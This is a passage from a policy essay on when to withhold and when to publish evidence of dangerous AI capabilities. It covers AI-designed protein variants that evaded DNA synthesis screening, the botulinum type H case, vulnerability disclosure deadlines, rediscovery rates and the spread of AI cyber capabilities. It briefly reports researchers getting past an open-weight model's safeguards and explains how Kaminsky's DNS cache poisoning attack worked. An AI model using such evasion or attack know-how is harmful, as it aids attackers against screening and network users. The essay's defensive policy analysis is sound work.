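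Before the patches, the tools recognised nearly all the proteins in their natural form but differed widely on the rewritten ones. Some flagged hardly any of the variants that were most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2024) report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that after the patches the tools caught an average of 97% of those variants but still missed 3%. Schneier (2025) notes in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* that only three of the four tools received updates, and that the tools still missed most of the variants that were unlikely to fold into the right shape. Those misses matter less, since a protein with the wrong shape probably does nothing.

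Around July 2024 the group told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and, at the same time, where to get the updated software. The consortium is an industry body of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. Horvitz (2025), in *When AI Meets Biology*, reports ten months of confidential work with partners and says the team delayed public disclosure until the protections were in place and widely adopted. A preprint followed in December 2024. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

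The repair took far less time than deciding what to publish, which Wittmann says took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some experts the team consulted said that nobody should ever share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. In this case, the fix did not determine when the evidence came out. The team had no agreed way to share hazardous data and had to invent one.

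### How good the fix was

The patches solved the problem only for orders that somebody screens. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. It also notes that the United States has no universal screening requirement, although federally funded researchers must buy from companies that screen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that screening will meaningfully reduce the risk only if roughly 80% of commercial providers do it and attackers cannot tell which ones don't. These figures don't show whether screening is widespread enough, because the first counts orders and the second counts providers. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks Congress to act this session.

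The study also did not establish how dangerous the original gap was, because the team made none of the proteins and so could not say whether the variants worked. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor, of Newcastle University and chief technology officer of a biotechnology company, took the risk seriously but stressed that making a useful quantity of working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory follow-up with harmless proteins, found that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

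The fix has worked so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools against a more determined form of evasion. Two handled it without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better. One of the original tools flagged too many harmless sequences, which would burden a company with false alarms. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues expect this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve, because it still relies on some resemblance to known threats.

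The next fix will probably have to predict what a sequence does, whatever it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and then moving on to more complicated functions. No such system was ready for use in July 2026, according to Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues. Schneier, a security expert, expects AI's ability to create deadly things to improve faster than its ability to detect their components. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, by contrast, suggests that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years before better protein design undermines it. Diggans wants someone to repeat the Paraphrase test every six months, which seems sensible because nobody can settle this disagreement in advance.

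A software patch closes a particular flaw permanently, so a finder can then publish the details. Screening is different because the screening tools and the design tools both keep changing. A variant that screening catches today will probably remain easy to catch, but a method for producing variants may become more useful as the design tools improve, and the developer cannot take it back once it is published. This is a reason to release the list of results before the method, even after the fix has spread.

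The project is still the best evidence that coordinated disclosure can work for a danger created by AI. It succeeded because the group strengthened a defence outside the AI design tools. Those tools were already public, so it was too late to change them, restrict them or guard their weights. The fix also depended on a checkpoint run by only a few companies, which were willing to repair it. Because the flaw that AI exposed was in the screening software, it was unusually easy to treat as a software vulnerability. There may be no such checkpoint for a model that is very good at imitating voices or manipulating people, and the project gives little reason to expect a comparable fix there.

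### Sharing what was still dangerous

The team had withheld some sensitive details from its manuscript. The reviewers at *Science* asked for more detail because they could not judge the work properly without it. The team responded with tiered access, which lets vetted people get the more sensitive material under agreed terms, and asked IBBIS to run it.

To decide what needed protection, the group asked whether publishing an item would make an attacker's task easier than it already was with public tools. Much of the material would not, and the *Science* paper contained considerably more data than the preprint. Alexanian recalls that some protein designers found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity because it included data.

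Three kinds of material did not pass. The rewritten sequences would save an attacker the work of producing them. A list that also showed which sequences the screening tools had caught would help an attacker more because, as Shevlane and Dafoe warn, anyone who knows how a detector responded can use its mistakes to design around it. The complete software would help most.

A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. An expert committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including terms on confidentiality. Alexanian says the requirements should not be hard for a legitimate researcher to meet. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they have none, and rejected applicants receive the reasons and can respond to them.

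The scheme also has to last as long as the material remains dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review permanently, modelled on Stanford University's endowed hundred-year study of AI. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement for hazardous information. The team designed the scheme for its original paper and used it again for the data from its 2026 follow-up.

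The arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify material "when risks subside", but Horvitz does not say how to measure this. Tiered access makes the omission less harmful because researchers can test the claims in the meantime. If a developer withheld the evidence from everyone under the same condition, it could do so indefinitely without breaking its commitment.

### The botulinum toxin that already had a treatment

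Ten years before the Paraphrase paper reached its reviewers, another group tried to withhold evidence until a defence existed. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case somebody uses it as a weapon. Scientists knew of seven types. On 7 October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby and named it type H. None of the antitoxins they tried for the known types neutralised it in mice.

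The journal usually required authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but it let Arnon's team withhold this one "until appropriate countermeasures were developed", as the editors put it in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. A year after the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, this looked like a careful compromise that warned the public without publishing the sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier life sciences paper from which authors had cut data over security concerns.

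The people responsible for countermeasures did not have the toxin, which made the arrangement worse than it looked. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had asked for the bacterial strain in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting in May 2012 because they needed it to test the antitoxin in the stockpile. The CDC received the strain in January 2014. The California department had told journalists that federal agencies wanted the sequence kept secret, but later admitted this was untrue.

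Other researchers could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School repeatedly asked for it and says that Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel thought that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories identify patients poisoned by type H. He also doubted that the sequence alone would be much use to a weapon maker and suspected that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, but he could not check any of this without the data.

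Within a year of receiving the strain, the CDC confirmed that the toxin was a hybrid, combining parts of types A and F, and found that the antitoxin already in the stockpile neutralised it, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. A team led by the Food and Drug Administration had to determine the sequence again from the bacterium. The team published *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014) on 11 December 2014, with Rummel as a co-author. The CDC's own paper, written with the University of Wisconsin, followed in June 2015.

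Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the first tests had given a different result because Arnon's team had used an older and possibly weaker military antitoxin. But the first tests were not entirely wrong. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types. The toxin was unusual, but the available treatment could handle it, which made it much less dangerous than a toxin with no treatment.

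The California department defended its caution by saying that there was no immediate threat and that it rarely dealt with matters of national security. In a commentary that CIDRAP's *Study* summarises, Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the federal advisory board on biosecurity, praised the authors for warning the public while removing dangerous details. But he thought that other laboratories should have had the strain earlier, perhaps before the papers appeared, and that qualified researchers could have received the sequence in confidence. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release.

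The authors were waiting for a countermeasure before publishing the sequence, but nobody could find out whether one existed without the material they were withholding. Once the CDC had the strain, it needed less than a year to find that the existing antitoxin worked. If it had received the strain in 2011, it could probably have reported this before the October 2013 papers went to press, and there might have been no reason to withhold the sequence. An AI developer could make the same mistake by promising to publish once defenders are ready while denying them the evidence they need to prepare.

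### Writing a condition that others can check

These cases suggest what a developer should settle when it announces that it is withholding something.

- **What will have happened.** The condition should name an event or a measurement, such as the release of a patch or a detection rate on a fixed set of tests. "When the risk is acceptable" names only the developer's opinion.
- **How far the fix must have spread.** The condition needs a measure of use, such as the share of DNA orders that pass through updated software.
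- **Which models it protects against.** If the evidence would be useful with a rival's model, or with no model, then retraining the developer's own model cannot be the condition.
- **Who checks, and with what.** Someone other than the developer should confirm that the condition has been met, and must have enough of the evidence to do so. The CDC had the expertise to test type H but for more than two years did not have the bacterium.
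- **Which part of the evidence it releases.** Test scores, prompts, outputs and methods become safe at different times, if at all.
- **What happens if the fix never comes.** Some capabilities may have no adequate defence, so the condition should include a date on which somebody reviews the decision and publishes the reasons for any further delay.

Suppose a developer finds that its model can design harmful proteins that DNA screening misses. It could announce that it will publish its detailed test results once the main screening tools catch 95% of a sealed set of designs and companies that fill 90% of DNA orders have installed the updated versions. An independent institute would hold the designs, run the tests and report progress every six months. After two years, the institute would either release the results or explain publicly why not. The designs and the method would stay under tiered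 access, with separate conditions.

The numbers in this example are arbitrary, but stating them would expose a disagreement that vague wording hides. The Paraphrase patches would have passed the first test, with an average of 97%, but would have failed the second if a fifth of orders go unscreened. The team still judged that adoption was wide enough to publish, which was reasonable because few people try to order dangerous proteins and screening companies could learn a lot from the paper. A developer with a more dangerous finding might reasonably set a stricter standard. In either case, outsiders could see which standard the developer had chosen and argue that it was too strict or too lax.

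"Until appropriate countermeasures were developed" is too vague for anyone to argue that the condition has been met. It leaves open whether a countermeasure has to work in mice or in patients, how well it has to work, and who decides that it is appropriate. It also implies that a countermeasure still has to be developed, when the first step was to find out whether the existing one worked. A checkable version would have required Arnon's team to send the strain to the CDC within a month, and to release the sequence if the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected against the toxin. Otherwise, the CDC would have reviewed the secrecy on a fixed date each year and published its reasons for continuing it.

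## How long evidence can be withheld

A release condition needs a review date in case the fix never comes, and the developer has to decide how far off to set it. People who find software flaws have argued for more than twenty years about how many days to wait before publishing. In November 2026, both Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines because AI had changed how long a flaw is likely to stay secret.

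### What a deadline is for

A deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch before attackers read about the flaw, and it stops the vendor from delaying indefinitely. A longer deadline allows more time for the patch but also lets the vendor delay longer.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) models this trade-off. In the model, a body acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, sets the deadline, and the vendor then decides how quickly to patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, but delay increases users' losses, because some attackers find the flaw on their own while it is secret and many more use it once it is public. The vendor bears only part of those losses, so it typically patches later than is best for everyone. The public body can correct this by shortening the deadline enough to make delay expensive for the vendor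 too.

In an invented example, a vendor can write a patch in 30 days for $2 million or in 120 days for $500,000. While the flaw is secret, attacks cost $20,000 a day, and the vendor bears a quarter of that through refunds and lost sales. Taking the extra 90 days saves the vendor $1.5 million but adds $1.8 million in losses, so the quick patch is better overall. But the vendor bears only $450,000 of those losses, so it chooses the slow patch. If the finder will publish on day 30, and attacks on unpatched software will then cost $100,000 a day, the same delay would cost $9 million. The vendor would bear $2.25 million of that, so it chooses the quick patch. If the vendor could not have finished before day 120 at any price, the deadline would have added $7.2 million in losses without producing a patch any sooner.

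Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the faulty feature, the public body should set a shorter deadline. This may leave users who cannot protect themselves worse off.

Finders rarely treat the publication date as fixed. CERT/CC advises finders and vendors to declare their policies in advance. It also lists reasons to publish earlier than planned, such as evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or a vendor that does not respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists.

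Coordinated disclosure depends on the vendor fearing that someone else will publish. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own AI model has no such fear unless an outsider already has the evidence.

### What the records of patches and attacks show

The best evidence that disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they found that a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day after disclosure as before it. For example, a vendor with a steady 1% chance of finishing each day would take 100 days on average, and one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were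 faster than the rest. The effect of disclosure may be smaller than this estimate if finders tended to publish when they knew that a patch was nearly ready.

Attackers respond to disclosure as well. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws they had first reported through limited channels. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. According to Siddharth Bhattacharya's summary, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the paper uses a non-linear regression, a Cox model (which estimates the risk that something will happen on a given day if it has not happened yet) and a Poisson model (which deals with counts).

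After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and firms not yet attacked faced a higher daily risk of a first attack. The total number of attacks hardly changed, because attacks both started and ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, since attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their earlier study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found that immediate disclosure slightly widened the spread of attacks and slightly reduced their number.

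They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many flaws, which suggests that attackers take advantage of busy defenders. This result has become more important since, because AI now keeps defenders busy nearly all the time.

Publishing a working exploit is riskier than publishing a description. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* used data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took about ten days longer to remove the flaw from their systems. Arora and colleagues measured how quickly vendors released patches, while Cyentia measured how quickly customers dealt with the flaw, so the two findings don't conflict. The ten-day delay may also have other causes. For example, exploits may appear early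 for products whose vendors and owners are slow anyway.

These studies are little help in deciding how long to withhold evidence of a dangerous capability. Nearly every software flaw they covered had a vendor that could repair it, so disclosure put pressure on someone who could act. The attackers were people working before AI could write exploits for them. The studies also counted attacks, most of which were ordinary intrusions. If disclosure makes a thousand intrusions happen a month earlier without increasing the total, the harm may be tolerable. For a weapon that could cause a disaster on its first use, the date of the first attack matters far more than the total number of attacks.

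### Rediscovery

Even if everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret, someone else can find it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. An embargo protects users if rediscovery is rare and nobody leaks the flaw. When rediscovery is common, attackers may already know about the flaw while the vendor is still working on the patch and users have had no warning.

Two 2017 estimates of how often different people independently find the same software flaw within a year differ widely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year, and that an exploit stays usable for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris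 studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system. They estimated that between 15% and 20% of flaws are discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

Much of the difference comes from the studies' data. The owners of RAND's collection wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to prefer flaws that other people would struggle to find. Ablon and Bogart would also have missed any rediscovery that was kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris used vendors' own records, which include duplicate reports of the same flaw. They studied popular products, and several of the vendors paid for reports, so many people were searching the same code. Neither rate applies to software in general. The rate from vendors' records is a closer fit for an ordinary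 browser flaw, and the RAND rate is closer for an obscure flaw in a specialised product.

A simple formula turns a rate into the life of a secret. If others rediscover a finding at a constant rate *r*, the chance that nobody else has it after time *T* is

e^(−*rT*)

where e is about 2.718. The average wait for a rediscovery is 1/*r*. If a rival needs 180 days on average, *r* is 1/180 per day. After 90 days, *rT* is 0.5 and the secret survives with a probability of 61%. After a year, the probability is 13%. The table compares this with the two estimates for software, using the upper end of the range from Herr, Schneier and Morris.

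| Time since the finding | RAND (5.7% a year) | Herr, Schneier and Morris (20% a year) | A rival needs 180 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99.5% | 98% | 85% |
| 60 days | 99% | 96% | 72% |
| 90 days | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 365 days | 94% | 80% | 13% |

At the rates of 2017, a 90-day embargo was fairly likely to hold. At the rate in the last column, it fails nearly 40% of the time. Having several rivals further shortens the time a finding stays secret, because their rates of discovery add up. If three independent rivals each need 180 days on average, the chance that none of them has the finding after 90 days is only 22%.

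The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate often changes. If 20% of Android flaws are rediscovered within 90 days, a constant rate would bring the total to 26% within 120 days, but Herr, Schneier and Morris found only a little over 21%. This is probably because vendors repair flaws and people then stop reporting them. The rate can also rise, for example when a better AI model comes out and many people run it on the same code.

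### The deadlines of November 2026

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic followed three days later. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out Project Zero's rules, and *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out Anthropic's.

| | Project Zero, old | Project Zero, new | Anthropic, old | Anthropic, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
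| In force | 2021 to November 2026 | From 13 November 2026 | To the end of 2026 | For flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |
| Time to publication if there is no patch | 90 days | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Wait between a patch and the full details | 30 days | No separate wait | 45 days | 30 days |

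Project Zero now publishes the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. The sooner the vendor releases one, the longer users have to install it before the details come out. A patch released on day 10 gives them 80 days, and one released on day 85 gives them five. The old policy gave them 30 days in both cases. By 2028 the deadline will fall to 30 days, so even a patch released on day 10 will leave users only 20 days to install it.

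Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change. First, AI helps attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several parties will find the same one. Second, AI helps attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the best simple assumption is that exploitation begins at once. Withholding details for another month then hides little and can give users a false sense of secrecy. Third, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It can no longer negotiate over whether each one counts as fixed, so it wants rules that computers can apply. A few exceptions remain, for flaws that are already public or under attack and for vendors that ask for earlier publication. The team may still make a rare exception for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

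Anthropic argues that a 90-day window made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months. It says that models can now help write fixes, and that different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot use the formula to check whether 30 days is right.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. Anthropic will work out a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. If a maintainer (a person who looks after a software project, often as a volunteer) does not answer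 within 15 days, down from 30 previously, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives serious flaws less time. A serious flaw does more harm to users if attackers find it first, which supports Anthropic's rule, but it also does more harm if the finder publishes it before a patch exists. A shorter deadline for serious flaws therefore makes sense only if vendors can usually meet it.

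They also disagree about the wait after a patch. Anthropic keeps a 30-day wait so that users can install the fix before detailed instructions for exploiting the flaw are public. A case from April 2026 supports Project Zero's view that such details matter less than they used to. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Advisories Are Now Exploit Specs* describes a flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing Python programs. Nobody had published an exploit, but attackers first used the flaw nine hours and 41 minutes after its disclosure, apparently by building an exploit from the advisory. Anthropic's wait may still hold back attackers with less skill or weaker tools, and it does little harm, since users need to know which version to install but rarely need the exploit.

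### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. According to Silvanovich, their main worry was that an immediate cut would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that engineers would repair the flaws with the nearest deadlines and neglect more dangerous ones reported by others. A vendor that knew it could not meet a deadline might also stop trying. Project Zero partly accepted these concerns and phased the reduction in over fourteen months.

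Anthropic's own reports give some weight to the last worry. Anthropic holds unpublished reports of high and critical flaws that have passed its 90-day deadline, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Some maintainers evidently need more than a deadline. But Anthropic did not publish when the 90 days ended, and maintainers who expect the finder to wait have little reason to hurry, so these cases do not show what a firm deadline would have achieved.

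Volunteers also complain that finders create work and leave others to do it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Lucas Holt asked that anyone who publishes a flaw found with AI at least use the AI to write a possible patch. Anthropic says it includes a patch or other mitigation where possible, and agrees on a pace before sending many reports to one project. A suggested patch still needs checking. Jeffrey Walton, replying in the same discussion, argued that a project needs a very thorough set of tests before it can rely on AI to find and sort its bugs, because people will sometimes give the results little scrutiny. Many small projects have no such tests, so AI may speed up attackers more than maintainers.

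Other maintainers would prefer less secrecy. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates the response to flaws in several large projects, began the discussion in April 2026 by asking whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI. His projects embargoed reports for at most 90 days. Reports were arriving faster than the few people allowed to see them could handle them, and the strain was causing accidental leaks. Developers were also pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help fixing the flaws. If Stanley made a report public at once, many more people could work on it.

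Stanley's colleagues gave him reasons to keep embargoes. Some companies that sell AI services promise not to train on customers' data, and in any case new data took around six months to reach a public model, longer than the embargo. Searching with AI also takes time and money, so one person finding a flaw this way does not prove that anyone could easily repeat it. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary. That seems the right conclusion for 2026, although the argument from time and money weakens each time models get cheaper. Schneier (2026) noted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that by September the programmer Simon Willison was passing on a warning that exploits now arrived too fast for existing open-source embargoes.

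### How quickly other developers match a capability

A dangerous capability is rediscovered when another developer builds a model that can do the same thing. Developers are all trying to make their models better at programming, which also gives the models some of the skill needed to break into computers. Another developer therefore doesn't have to find the capability by chance, as it would a software flaw.

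Cyber abilities provide the best evidence of how fast other developers catch up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. OpenAI was already close behind with GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the two models, both tested that April, as two of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen.

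Both models were closed, so users could reach them only through their developers' services. AISI mainly wanted to know how long similar abilities take to appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run in private. It gave models 70 short tasks, from exercises for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. It also placed them in simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack on about twenty machines. AISI estimated that this attack would take a human expert about twenty hours.

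GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks. During most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that the model's cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

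AISI warned that this gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. Within weeks, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

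In under five months, a freely available model nearly matched an ability that Anthropic had restricted in April. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes GLM-5.3 as near the older Mythos Preview in building exploits. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and benefits if customers distrust open-weight models, but CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks.

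These gaps run between release dates and may differ from how long an ability stays secret. A developer often knows what its model can do weeks or months before release, which makes the real lead longer. But a rival may have an equally strong model and say nothing, which makes the lead shorter. Once an ability spreads, many more people can also afford to use it. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro resembled, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro.

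A gap of four to seven months is close to the 180 days in the worked example, but the constant-rate formula describes it badly. Under that formula, a rival is as likely to catch up in the first week as in the twentieth, if it hasn't already. Developers improve their models step by step, so the chance that a particular rival catches up starts low and then rises steeply. For a developer with a clear lead, the chance that no rival has caught up may be higher than the formula's 61% after 90 days and much lower than its 13% after a year. Developers also rarely know whether they have a clear lead, as the arrival of GPT-5.5 in the same month shows.

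How long withholding evidence remains useful depends partly on who else develops the capability. If another closed developer reaches it and guards it well, attackers gain nothing directly, and the withheld prompts and outputs may be as dangerous as before. If the capability appears in an open-weight model, attackers can produce similar outputs themselves, so secrecy about the first model protects very little.

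### Shorter secrecy or an earlier start

When a capability spreads quickly, shorter embargoes seem warranted, as they did in software. Secrecy stops being useful sooner, but while it lasts, people who don't know about the capability are not preparing for it. Publishing earlier helps only if it leads someone to start work earlier, however.

When defenders start preparing matters more than when everyone else can read the details. Suppose defenders need 120 days to prepare, and an open-weight model will have the capability 150 days after the developer finds it. If the developer tells nobody until it publishes on day 90, defenders finish on day 210, after 60 days of exposure. If it publishes on day 30, they finish on day 150, just in time. If it tells defenders in confidence on the first day, they finish on day 120, with a month to spare, even if it still publishes the evidence on day 90.

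Project Glasswing followed this approach. Fasano and colleagues report that it let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Software is not protected until a patch is installed, so the number of discoveries overstates how much safer it became. The head start was still useful, and defenders would not have had it if Anthropic had published everything in April.

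A column in Lawfare concludes from the spread of these models that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argues that they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That is probably right over several years, but a delay of a few months can still be useful because it gives defenders time to secure their systems.

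Confidential warnings go mostly to large companies and governments, so a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may hear nothing until publication. A long private phase therefore protects some people but leaves others exposed for longer. This is the best argument for keeping the public deadline short, even when selected defenders start work on the first day, and for telling the public early that a capability exists.

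Findings from 2026 suggest that developers should review withheld evidence of cyber capabilities within about four months, the shorter end of the gap AISI measured, or sooner if an open-weight model reaches a similar level. By the time of the review, withholding much of the material will offer little protection, so the developer should have to give a specific reason for each part it continues to withhold. Individual exploits should follow the shorter deadlines for software flaws.

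Four months would be a poor guide for biology. AISI tested only cyber abilities and says that its results support no inference about others. Even if biological capabilities spread just as fast, defences might take years, and a second capable model would not make a corrected laboratory procedure safe to print. A deadline that required publication after four months would then put people at risk without speeding up the work of anyone who could protect them. In that case, the deadline should instead require an outside review of whether to keep withholding the evidence, and defenders should have the evidence from the start.

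## Announcing a finding before its details can be published

A developer that withholds evidence for months can still tell the public on the first day that the evidence exists. This early notice is usually the first step of staged disclosure, in which the finder releases more detail over time until the full evidence is public. The notice gives defenders time to prepare, but it may also tell attackers enough to find the flaw themselves, and the evidence may turn out to be weaker than the announcement suggested.

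### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer called a resolver, often run by an internet provider, gets each address from the server responsible for the name and stores it for a while. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to make resolvers store false addresses. Someone who typed the name of their bank's website could then reach a criminal's copy of the site. The weakness was in the design of DNS, so it affected many vendors' products.

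A resolver accepts an answer only if it carries the same identification number as the question. There are 65,536 possible numbers, and a forger has to guess the right one before the real answer arrives. Engineers had known this for years and thought it tolerable, because a forger who failed had to wait until the resolver's stored copy of the real answer expired, often a day later. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking the resolver for names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com, so that each question gave him a new chance to forge an answer. Each forged answer also gave a false address for the server responsible for all of example.com, so one success gave the forger control of every name in the domain. If a forger gets 100 guesses in before each real answer, the chance of success per question is 100/65,536, or about 0.15%. After about 450 questions, which may take less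 than a minute, the forger has an even chance of having succeeded.

In March 2008 sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. On 8 July the main vendors released their patches together, and Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed. He kept the method back for the Black Hat security conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly before then. The patch revealed little about the method. It made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port (a numbered channel on the computer), so a forger had to guess the port as well. Because this blocks many kinds of forgery, anyone who studied the patch could see that the flaw involved guessing, but not how Kaminsky's method worked.

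Some researchers doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. One of them, Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security, changed his mind after Kaminsky explained the details to him in confidence, and publicly vouched for the finding. On 21 July, thirteen days into the planned twenty-nine days of secrecy, another researcher, Thomas Dullien, posted a guess that was close to the truth. Matasano then published an explanation it had prepared in advance. It soon took the post down, but copies had already spread, and two days later anyone could download a working exploit.

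The notice clearly helped people find the flaw, because it revealed that DNS contained something worth looking for. But the patch came out the same day, so attackers had no head start on defenders. Among people who tested their resolvers on Kaminsky's website, the share with the flaw fell from 86% in the first days to 52% by late July. These people were probably more careful than most, so the true share was likely higher. At the end of July, attackers used the flaw against an AT&T resolver in Texas. The evidence fully supported the announcement, and the thirteen days of secrecy were useful even though the secret got out early. Confidential briefing won over an influential sceptic, but it also gave his company the details, which the company leaked.

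### A week's warning from OpenSSL

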